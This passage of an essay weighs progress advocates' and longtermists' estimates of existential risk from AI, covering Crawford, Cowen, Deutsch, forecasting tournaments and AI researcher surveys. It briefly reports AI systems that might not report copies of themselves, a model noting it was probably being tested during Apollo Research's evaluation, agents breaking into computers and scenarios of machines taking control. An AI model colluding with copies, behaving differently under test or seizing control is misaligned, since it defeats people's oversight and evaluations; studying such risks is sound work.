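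On AI, Pinker argued that pessimists confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to humans but engineers need not give to machines. He also found the usual catastrophe story inconsistent, because the humans in it are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Real engineers, he argued, develop technology gradually, testing and correcting it as they go. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, because that is what building bridges means.

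Russell, however, is among the best-known people warning about AI, and he answered Pinker in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it, so nobody can cite that culture as a reason to stop pointing out failures. He also noted that safety culture had not prevented Chernobyl or Fukushima. Pinker's argument about motives also doesn't answer Carlsmith's case for AI risk, which requires only a system that plans well and for which power is useful, not one that wants to dominate. The argument about testing is better, but it assumes that tests would reveal the problem and that companies in a race would wait for the results.

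Crawford avoids Russell's main objection because he wants people to look for failures. But solutionism doesn't determine how hard the problems are, so two solutionists might put the risk at 1% and 30%. The first may think that almost any serious attempt at safe AI will succeed and that mistakes will do little harm. The second may think that the obvious methods will fail for subtle reasons and that one mistake could be fatal.

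### People as managers of AI

Crawford's fullest account of the future with AI is in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of essays he finished publishing online in October 2025. MIT Press will publish a revised version as a book, probably in early 2027, according to The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*.

In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford (2025) expects people to move into management as AI takes over their tasks. A programmer will lead a team of AI programmers. Once AI can lead the team, many more people will run companies. Once AI can run the companies as well, humanity will be something like a board of directors that sets goals and checks whether AI is achieving them.

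The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, until they can no longer influence what happens. He replies that AI can also help with the oversight. One system can test code that another wrote or look for flaws in its designs, and several can debate a question before a panel of AI judges. People would still have to demand reasons, audit the systems and replace the bad ones. He says none of this will happen automatically. Oversight also requires several different AI models, because a system might not report a copy of itself. Using different models would make it less likely that all the safeguards fail together, though models from different companies could still share a flaw if the companies trained them in similar ways.

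Crawford tried this kind of management in early 2026, when he spent six weeks writing software with AI agents (Crawford 2026). One agent wrote no automated tests, a basic precaution, and he realised this only after the app became buggy. The agents improved after he gave them written instructions on good practice. Three or four agents working in parallel took all his attention, and he thought he could direct them only because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry. In his *Manifesto*, he imagines a hundred AI assistants for every person, which he calculates American computing power could support in about 2037. If four agents can fully occupy an expert, a hundred would need AI managers, and people would stay in charge only if those managers reported to them honestly.

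He doesn't take that honesty for granted. In his newsletter of 20 February 2026, Crawford discussed an Anthropic paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, which raises the possibility that powerful systems will fail incoherently instead of steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Such failures would resemble industrial accidents, a problem engineers have a good record of solving. He agreed that people underrate this scenario, but he doubted that the finding would hold as AI improves, because a more coherent system is better able to pursue the wrong goal. He found the classic misalignment scenario no less worrying than before.

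"No less worrying than before" suggests that he was already concerned, so he isn't a convert. His view of AI's present abilities changed more clearly. In 2025 he wrote that AI was far from fulfilling the boldest predictions, but by March 2026 he thought it was obvious that AI would change the world, because agents had become good enough to write whole programs. New evidence sometimes made him less impressed, too. When AI agents appeared to be organising themselves on Moltbook, a social network built for them, he gave the episode less weight after seeing claims that people had prompted many of the most interesting posts.

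The same newsletter quotes other writers whom progress advocates read. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to news that AI had written a web browser in three million lines of code by saying he would have been more impressed by 3,000 lines and a mathematical proof that the browser's main security barrier had no bugs. Because code was becoming so easy to produce, he thought the next challenge was to bring all software up to the highest standard of security. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, called for stronger infrastructure, better preparation for pandemics and clear rules on who is liable for what an AI agent does. Dean Ball, another policy writer, worried more about regulation. He criticised a proposed New York law that would make estate agents who use AI carry out annual impact assessments, arguing that people stop experimenting with a tool once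 they have to file paperwork on it.

Buterin and Krier propose work that people still have to do. Their remarks would make sense whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 20%, so the only confidence they imply is that both men think the work is worth doing.

### Stagnation as a danger

Crawford told Collier that effective altruists tend to think progress is almost unstoppable, so even an all-out effort to slow it might gain only a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. Progress advocates think progress is fragile. Most inventive periods in history were short, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going and accelerated. Someone who thinks progress is unstoppable would see a pause in AI development as a delay, but Crawford worries that caution in one field could become a lasting habit in others.

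Crawford thinks that public attitudes are one of the main causes of the recent slowdown. On The Roots of Progress, he recalls that even in the Britain of the 1820s, which put up a statue to James Watt, one critic of the railways hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. He blames an obsession with safety for stunting nuclear power, delaying medical treatments and stopping useful clinical trials. Collier agrees that the United States made a terrible mistake in overregulating nuclear power. She adds that the public's fear grew partly out of very reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons.

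If progress stopped, humanity would face new diseases and natural disasters with only the defences it already had. A permanent halt could count as an existential catastrophe, though a century of slow progress would not. Some longtermists also worry about stagnation. William MacAskill gave it a chapter in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and argued that a civilisation that stalls at a dangerous level of technology stays exposed to the danger for longer.

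How much stagnation adds to existential risk depends on the annual hazard. If the hazard stayed at the average that Ord's estimate implies, every extra century of exposure would be as dangerous as this one. People who already accept high estimates therefore have the most reason to see stagnation as an existential risk. For someone who thinks the hazard is low, most of the harm is lost prosperity.

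The belief that progress is fragile also does little to lower estimates of AI risk. Crawford thinks progress in general could stall over generations, but he doesn't expect AI to. AI is attracting hundreds of billions of dollars and much of Silicon Valley's talent, and he predicts that any walls in its way "will crumble before we run into them".

### When solved problems are evidence about the next one

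According to the summary of a *Manifesto* chapter by Roots of Progress, believing that people will find the next solution is not blind optimism, because humans are problem-solving animals. This argument generalizes from past cases, and how far it holds depends on what happens when people fail.

Suppose a new technology will cause k serious accidents before engineers make it safe, and each accident has an independent chance q of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving them all is then (1 − q)^k.

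| Chance that an accident is final (q) | 5 accidents | 20 accidents | 100 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

The chance that humanity would not recover from a city fire was practically zero. When Chicago burned in 1871, other cities survived to learn from it, and humanity could survive hundreds of such fires while it learned. The history of fire shows that people do learn from disasters, and roughly how many they needed. It is almost no help in estimating the chance that humanity would not recover from a disaster caused by a different technology. If that chance is 10% for each disaster, humanity is in danger even if it learns quickly.

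The induction is strongest in cases like the Waymo self-driving taxi accident that Crawford described in the February newsletter. A child stepped out from behind a parked car, and the taxi braked from 17 miles an hour and hit the child at 6, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the accident to the federal safety regulator the same day. By Waymo's own estimate, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles an hour, with more than five times the energy. Crawford cautioned that only a full investigation would show who was at fault. But the accident was small, and investigators could study it and engineers could correct whatever they found.

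Crawford grants on The Roots of Progress that weaknesses often stay invisible until a disaster reveals them, and that some disasters may be too catastrophic for anyone to learn from. He also understands why some AI safety researchers reject any measure that could not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable, since half-measures can create a false sense of security. But he finds this all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive. He argues that people should accept every measure that adds some safety, because history suggests that many partial measures add up to resilience.

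This is good advice even when the danger is great. A partial measure that cut q from 10% to 5% would raise the chance of surviving five accidents from 59% to 77%. It is a weaker reason to expect survival, because it is based on past disasters that left plenty of survivors. Nielsen describes the underlying difficulty as one of supply, since science keeps adding to people's power to do damage and society has to supply enough safety to match.

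Crawford gives a better reply in his history of safety, which is that people no longer have to wait for a disaster to learn how to prevent one. Merrill inspected the wiring in Chicago before it could start a fire, and drug companies run trials before they sell a drug. Because people can learn from tests and small failures, they need fewer serious accidents to learn from. The case for optimism about AI therefore relies heavily on testing, and Crawford's own newsletter contains some evidence against it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found no egregious misalignment in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested.

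The newsletter also reproduces a warning from Chris Painter, who works on preparing for powerful AI. He wrote that over the previous year, models had become so good at question-and-answer tests of dangerous abilities that the tests could no longer rule much out, and that the alternatives were either rough or slow and expensive. He asked whether society would wait to act until somebody had shown that a danger was real from start to finish. X-ray technicians learned about the dangers of radiation that way, and most of the people who needed that knowledge survived to use it.

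## The case against giving a number at all

Crawford expects people to solve the problems that new technology brings, but he attaches no probability to this. Some progress advocates think that nobody could justify one, because the evidence can't support 1%, 20% or any other number. Declining to give a figure is different from giving a low estimate such as 1%, which is a claim about the world and needs evidence.

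A person who estimates the risk and a person who declines to would bet differently. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2050. A person who puts the chance at 1% should be willing to buy the ticket for 50 cents or sell it for $2. A person with no estimate may refuse both trades, and might buy only at a few cents and sell only at $60.

### Deutsch on the growth of knowledge

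The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general argument against giving a number in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he develops an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. What happens to a civilisation depends on what its people discover, because discoveries give them new weapons, new medicines and new aims. Nobody can know today what a future discovery will be, since anyone who knew would already have made it. So nobody can predict a civilisation's future from current knowledge. Deutsch thinks this rules out probabilities as well as firm predictions, because a forecaster can't assign probabilities to outcomes that nobody has thought of.

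Deutsch calls forecasts about civilisation prophecy because they depend on what people will learn in the meantime. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead because nothing people learn before then is likely to change the moon's orbit. He thinks forecasts about civilisation lean towards pessimism because they can include an engineered virus, which would resemble existing viruses, but not a defence that nobody has invented.

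But forecasters miss future dangers as well as future remedies. Someone writing in 1900 would have foreseen neither antibiotics nor the hydrogen bomb. Ord also tries to allow for the efforts people will make to protect themselves, though he may allow too little.

People can sometimes forecast how often they will succeed without knowing what they will discover. A drug company doesn't know which of its compounds will work, but it can expect about one in ten of those that enter human trials to reach the market. That estimate is based on thousands of earlier trials, and nobody has a comparable record of controlling machines smarter than people. Deutsch's argument is therefore most persuasive against precise figures for unprecedented technologies, and those figures make up most of Ord's total.

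Deutsch is an optimist, but his optimism doesn't follow from his argument about prediction. He holds that people with the right knowledge can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve. They might not get that knowledge in time. Patel put to Cowen another argument he had heard from Deutsch, that free societies innovate faster than their enemies and so will find defences before their enemies find ways to kill everyone. But this is itself a forecast about the growth of knowledge. Cowen replied that it might be true, but that destroying is much easier than building, and that he worried more about an unstable general or a false warning of a missile attack than about a tyranny with better bombs.

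### Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, while a company launching a product unlike any before it faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Using p(doom) as his example, Crawford says in his dialogue with Collier that effective altruists treat putting a probability on any claim as almost a duty, whereas progress advocates are more likely to refuse when there are too many unknowns.

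He also gives the example of Bostrom, a careful forecaster whose worries changed. In the essay that introduced differential technological development, Bostrom thought humanity might have to build advanced AI sooner to protect itself from self-replicating nanotechnology. Longtermists now worry far more about AI than nanotechnology, which doesn't have its own row in Ord's table. This is a good reason to distrust rankings of future dangers, though it doesn't show whether estimates of the total risk are too high or too low.

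Collier agrees with some of this. She thinks that p(doom) figures can create a false sense of rigour, and that her own community is probably getting the answer wrong. She often tells other effective altruists to rely less on their models, although building one makes her consider things she would otherwise miss. But she doesn't accept that the risk is unknowable. Most arguments about AI concern how existing systems might perform over the next few years or decades. She says that refusing to make any forecast amounts to claiming that nobody can tell whether we are heading for a technological explosion or several more centuries of business as usual. She would find it more plausible to say that the case against doom is overwhelming, but that would be a disagreement about the facts.

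Her reply works against a complete refusal but less well against a partial one. Someone might forecast AI's abilities but see no basis for estimating how likely humanity is to permanently lose control. If they accept Carlsmith's first three figures, which multiply to 21%, but refuse to estimate the rest, the risk from Carlsmith's scenario lies between 0% and 21%, which is a wide range but still rules out higher estimates.

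### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023) made the best-known case for agnosticism about AI. He argues that nobody at the start of the age of printing had any real idea what the press would bring, from the scientific revolution to the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or fossil fuels either. He concludes that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but not the medium- or long-term ones. He therefore answers predictions of high risk with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely.

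Cowen also suspects that the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a very different world would hold together. He calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

Cowen still recommends going ahead with AI. Most Americans alive today have known only a period in which their country dominated much of the world and technology changed slowly. Cowen expects that stability to end anyway, so stopping AI wouldn't preserve it. AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and he would rather the United States led its development than China. A person could accept this comparison of two uncertain futures and still think both very dangerous.

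Cowen had earlier sounded less agnostic. In an interview from before GPT-4's release, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never found it convincing that AI would destroy the world, because it didn't think and didn't interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do so. These are reasons for a low estimate, and evidence can count against them. They look weaker now that AI agents can carry out long tasks by themselves and have broken into another company's computers.

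Two months after the essay, Roberts (2023) interviewed Cowen for the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Cowen argued that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that was far from certain. In a later interview with Patel, he defended his doubts about very rapid growth from AI by saying that expert opinion and the markets supported them.

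Market prices are also some evidence about extinction. In standard economic models, people save less if they doubt they will live to spend the money, so if investors believed in a 5% annual risk of extinction, real interest rates would be about five percentage points higher. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk over a century implies an average annual risk of 0.18%, which would raise rates by less than a fifth of a point, too little to detect among everything else that moves them. Market prices can therefore be evidence against a high near-term risk, but they are hardly any evidence against Ord's estimate.

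### Does uncertainty make the risk small?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI and effective altruism, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea how they will go. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to Cowen's reasoning and tried three ways of making sense of it.

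Cowen might mean that inventions don't wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't until somebody shows otherwise. Alexander answers that this depends on what we compare AI with. No major invention since agriculture has killed everyone, but he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor. (His count is generous, since some of those species probably evolved into the next one and were not its victims.)

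Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander imagines an alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, but listing a hundred possibilities wouldn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone could lengthen the list by dividing them more finely. Cowen might instead mean that an unproven danger counts as zero risk. Alexander compares that reasoning to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people.

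Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a similar flaw. He would give a 50% probability to any statement about which he knew nothing. But "AI kills everyone", "AI brings a golden age" and "AI changes very little" would each get 50%. At most one of them can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. Complete ignorance doesn't support a high number any more than a low one. Alexander has a stronger argument when he asks what Cowen means by "distant", which could be 1%, 5–10% or even 33%. If it means "too small to worry about", Cowen has made an estimate and should give a reason for it.

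Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Cowen's essay. He agrees with Cowen about most technologies, and he wanted to go ahead with the AI systems of the time. But he denies that the danger from more powerful systems depends on any one scenario. If people build machines that are faster and more intelligent than they are, and that can copy themselves and pursue goals, he expects the machines to take control by one route or another, and he thinks most of what they might do with it would be terrible for humanity. Even if each route is as unlikely as Cowen says, the total risk could be high, because fifty mutually exclusive disasters with a 1% chance each add up to a 50% chance of disaster.

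Mowshowitz also reinterprets Cowen's examples. He argues that someone who watched early humans master fire might reasonably have guessed that humans would come to dominate the other animals, even though nobody could have foreseen the details of history. This is a good answer to the claim that long-range prediction is hopeless, but it doesn't establish that machines would take control or that they would care little about people. Many AI researchers disagree with him on those factual questions.

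### Cowen's long-run pessimism

Cowen is much less agnostic about war. In a talk at St Andrews, *Tyler Cowen on effective altruism* (2022), he again argued that small annual chances of a major nuclear war add up, and concluded that the world as we know it probably has less than a thousand years left. He thought such a war would set civilisation back by many millennia, with no obvious way to recover, and leave the survivors unable to deflect an asteroid. If the survivors never recovered, the war would be an existential catastrophe even though it didn't kill everyone.

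If the risk is constant, his half-joking remark that humanity has 700 or 800 years left converts to about 13% a century, assuming he meant an average of 700 years. If he meant a median, so that humanity has an even chance of surviving 700 years, the risk per century is 1 − (1/2)^(1/7), or about 9%.

But Cowen doesn't expect the hazard to stay constant. He thinks powerful weapons will get cheaper and that more people will be able to destroy a large part of the world. He asked Patel what would happen when a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. If the hazard started at zero and rose steadily, a median of 700 years would imply a risk of only 1.4% in the first century.

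Cowen had given lower figures two years before his interview with Patel. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Wiblin (2018) asked him how likely it was that neither humans nor a successor species would exist in a hundred or a thousand years. Cowen called the chance extremely small for a hundred years. For a thousand he said at least 10%, but he meant a return to a much poorer and more violent way of life, perhaps with roving bands ruling the earth, rather than extinction.

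| What Cowen may have meant | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 700 years, constant hazard | 13% | 76% |
| Median of 700 years, constant hazard | 9% | 63% |
| Median of 700 years, hazard rising steadily from zero | 1.4% | 76% |
| At least 10% in 1,000 years, constant hazard | at least 1% | at least 10% |

The first two rows are close to Ord's one in six, but they depend on a constant hazard, which Cowen rejects. His other statements are consistent with a risk this century of about 1% to above 10%. He told Wiblin there was easily a 5% chance that two countries would each use one nuclear weapon against the other within 30 years. At a constant rate, that would be 16% a century, but he didn't know how much damage such a limited exchange would do to the rest of the world. Beyond this century, he may be more pessimistic than many longtermists, because he expects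 the hazard to rise, while they hope it will fall once humanity gets through a time of perils.

Cowen and Ord also disagree about the likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over the next century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Cowen said at St Andrews that he was at least fifty times as worried about nuclear war as some effective altruists he knew were. He also wasn't confident that people could make AI safe, because he thought that even if alignment worked for 97% of systems, the remaining 3% might be able to take over. But he saw AI mainly as a contest between nations, and he doubted that effective altruists had anything in particular to add on how to prevent a war over Ukraine or Taiwan.

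This forecast is hard to reconcile with the agnosticism of Cowen's 2023 essay. If nobody can predict the long-term effects of radical technology, nobody can know that war will still threaten civilisation after several centuries of such technology. Cowen could reply that his forecast extends a long historical record of wars, whereas powerful AI has no such record. He thinks Steven Pinker's data on the decline of violence fit equally well with major wars becoming rarer but worse. He told Patel that when he asked Pinker about very cheap nuclear weapons and got no good answer, he revised his view "in Bayesian terms" and became more confident that he was right. A Bayesian revision starts from a prior probability, so Cowen must already have had one.

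### Deciding without a number

People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide what to do about it. If a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do harm worth V, then by expected value the precaution is worth buying when the risk is greater than C/(f × V). For a $10 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, the break-even risk is about 1 in 34,000, even if we count only the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, roughly the value that US agencies use. Anyone who rejects the programme must think the risk is lower than that, doubt that the programme would work that well, or reject this kind of calculation.

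A range is often enough for a decision. Someone who can say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20% should buy this programme, because the whole range is above its break-even point, and should turn down a measure that makes sense only if the risk is above 50%. The lack of a number matters when the break-even point falls inside the range, as it would for a long pause in AI development that was worthwhile at 5% but not at 1%. They then need another rule. A cautious person might plan for the worst figure in the range and support the pause. With the same evidence, a person who thinks progress is fragile might oppose the pause because they believe that whoever wants to stop progress must prove the danger first.

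Cowen's and Crawford's choices are compatible with a wide range of estimates. Cowen has funded some work on alignment, and Crawford wants companies to test models thoroughly before release, so neither acts as though the risk were zero. Their opposition to a general halt is weaker evidence of a low estimate than it seems, because both have other reasons for it. Cowen doesn't believe that countries would cooperate, and Crawford fears overregulation and stagnation. In an example with invented figures, Mowshowitz supposes that an AI built quickly in America has a 50% chance of killing everyone and one built in China has a 75% chance. It could then make sense for America to race ahead, even though the risk would still be 50%.

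## How large the gap is when people are asked for numbers

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives a better measure of the disagreement than Ord's table and Cowen's remarks do, because its 169 participants gave probabilities for the same events by the same dates. Ord and Cowen addressed different questions, so subtracting one's figure from the other's doesn't measure how much they disagree.

### The tournament of 2022

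The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams on the tournament's biological forecasts, 89 of the participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The experts specialised in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or other subjects relevant to existential risk.

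Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams drawn from their own group, joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally read what another team had written. The teams summarised the main arguments on each side. Many of the 59 questions were about events only a few years away.

Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. They asked each participant for a personal forecast and a prediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would say, then rewarded those whose predictions of others were closest. They also gave prizes for written arguments that persuaded other people.

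The questions covered global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. The organisers did not ask about the broader category of existential catastrophe, probably because it is harder to define. Neither definition would cover a future in which machines took permanent control but left eight billion people alive.

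### The estimates for 2100

The totals in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the other figures come from the institute's reports on particular threats. All figures are medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
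| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields, and the totals come from experts of all kinds. If the yearly risk is constant, the totals for extinction work out to 7.6% a century for the experts and 1.3% for the superforecasters. Even the experts' figure is less than half of Ord's one in six, although his also includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

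Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, at 4%. They gave 1% to natural pandemics, 0.8% to engineered ones, and 0.05% to other natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. They put extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%. Teams did not debate the pathogen figures, because the institute's funders worried that discussion might spread dangerous ideas. The organisers collected those figures in a separate survey afterwards.

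The two groups differed more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe than about whether one would happen. As a rough guide, dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that experts expected about 30% of global catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about 11%. The superforecasters' share also varied by cause, from about 18% for AI to 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. Several teams argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, because millions live in remote places and no attacker would have much reason to hunt them down. AI may have seemed more likely to cause extinction because, unlike a virus or a bomb, it could keep looking for survivors.

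A survey after the tournament asked how the risk would change if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on that assumption, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so doubts about whether such AI would arrive were part of the disagreement but probably not most of it.

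### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, wrote later that seeing everyone else's forecasts had hardly affected his own.

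If two people trust each other's judgement and have the same evidence, their views should move closer together. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants instead looked for evidence to support what they already thought, which is easier to do when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

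The format may be partly to blame. Participants complained that they were typing comments to mostly anonymous strangers, that replies took a week or more, and that the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. Some answers were careless. One participant remembered a forecaster who expected fewer than a hundred more people ever to live. But better discussion might not have helped much, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up project in which the two sides put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 0.12%.

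### Whom the two groups represent

Superforecasters are a stand-in for people who give low estimates, not a sample of progress advocates. The institute chose them because they had forecast elections, wars and economic data well, regardless of whether they wanted faster growth, and some may never have heard of progress studies.

The experts are an imperfect stand-in for longtermists. About 42% of them said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised for participants on the movement's forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked applicants about their views on existential risk. People who already find the subject important are more likely to apply and to spend several months on the tournament. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters,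 so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed.

This mixture could account for much of the gap. If people who go to effective altruism meetups put extinction at 10% on average and everybody else put it at 3%, whatever their expertise, the experts' average would be 5.9% and the superforecasters' 3.6%, even though neither knowledge of AI nor forecasting skill had affected the estimates. These numbers are invented, but they show why the tournament can't be read as a comparison of subject knowledge with forecasting skill. The mixture could also understate the gap between the two movements, because more than half of the experts had not been to a meetup and their median may be lower than that of committed longtermists.

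None of the studies described here set out to sample progress advocates. Among the movement's best-known writers, Crawford and Deutsch decline to give a probability. Cowen has given rough figures for the collapse of civilisation, from about 1% to more than 10% a century, a range that includes the medians of both superforecasters and experts. One person's remarks aren't nearly enough to calculate an average for the movement.

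### Tiny probabilities and distant dates

People are bad at putting numbers on very unlikely events, and the wording of a question can affect their answers more than their opinions do. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When it asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, when it asked for odds in the form "1 in so many" and showed different examples of unlikely events.

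An employee of the institute thought that the wording had less effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities every week. That seems right, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of ten and the experts' by a factor of a hundred, the experts would have ended up with the lower estimate, at 0.06% against 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the figures may be too high or too low.

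Earlier estimates may also have influenced participants. The background material for the AI questions listed seven, and four of them were exactly 5%. Someone who believed the risk was 30% might have been reluctant to seem so much more alarmed than people who had published estimates, and someone who believed it was 0.001% might have felt reckless giving such a low number.

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 for another three-quarters of a century, or ever if humanity dies out. Reciprocal scoring, used as a substitute, rewards people for predicting what their colleagues think, and colleagues can all be wrong. Participants who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of their group's median. This would be good evidence for the low figures if people who predict opinions well also predicted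 the distant future well, which nobody has shown. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say, and they belong to a small community whose members have talked to one another for years. Ordinary accuracy doesn't favour either side so far, because the two groups did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

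### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked many more people about AI alone. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The main question on extinction was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That outcome is closer to existential catastrophe than anything in the tournament, and the question has no deadline.

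AI Impacts randomly gives respondents different versions of the question to see how much the wording matters. In its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one version limited the question to the next hundred years, and another asked only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The median answer to the version about control was 10%, compared with 5% for the other two, although it should have been the lowest because that version leaves out every other way AI might cause the same disaster.

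The most recent results appeared in September 2026, from answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the main question, with about a quarter of respondents answering 25% or higher.

The median had doubled since 2023, but opinion may have changed much less. People like round numbers, and many who might say 7% say 5% or 10% instead, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more goes from just under half to just over half. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, answered roughly 10% or more. In 2024, with the three versions combined, the share was 51%.

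AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses to take its survey and got replies from about a tenth of them, of which it could use 1,580. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025), who leads the surveys, defends the method used in the 2023 round, when 15% responded. She explains that the invitation concealed the topic, so worried people had no special reason to accept. AI Impacts also paid respondents, and 95% of those who began the survey reached its last page. Even if everyone who gave up had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. That doesn't rule out a difference between the minority who opened the survey and the majority who never did. Some researchers may also have guessed the topic, since the earlier rounds were widely reported.

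Less carefully chosen samples give more dramatic figures. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found these people through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented.

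The AI Impacts respondents are not a proxy for effective altruists either, but their median equals Ord's figure for AI. Even so, they did not favor slowing down overall. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one. People can also give a disaster a 10% chance without making it their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

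### A second panel in 2026

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and asked them about global catastrophe again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the overall forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI.

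| Global catastrophe from AI | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 2% | 0.88% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2.1% | 5% | 2.4% |

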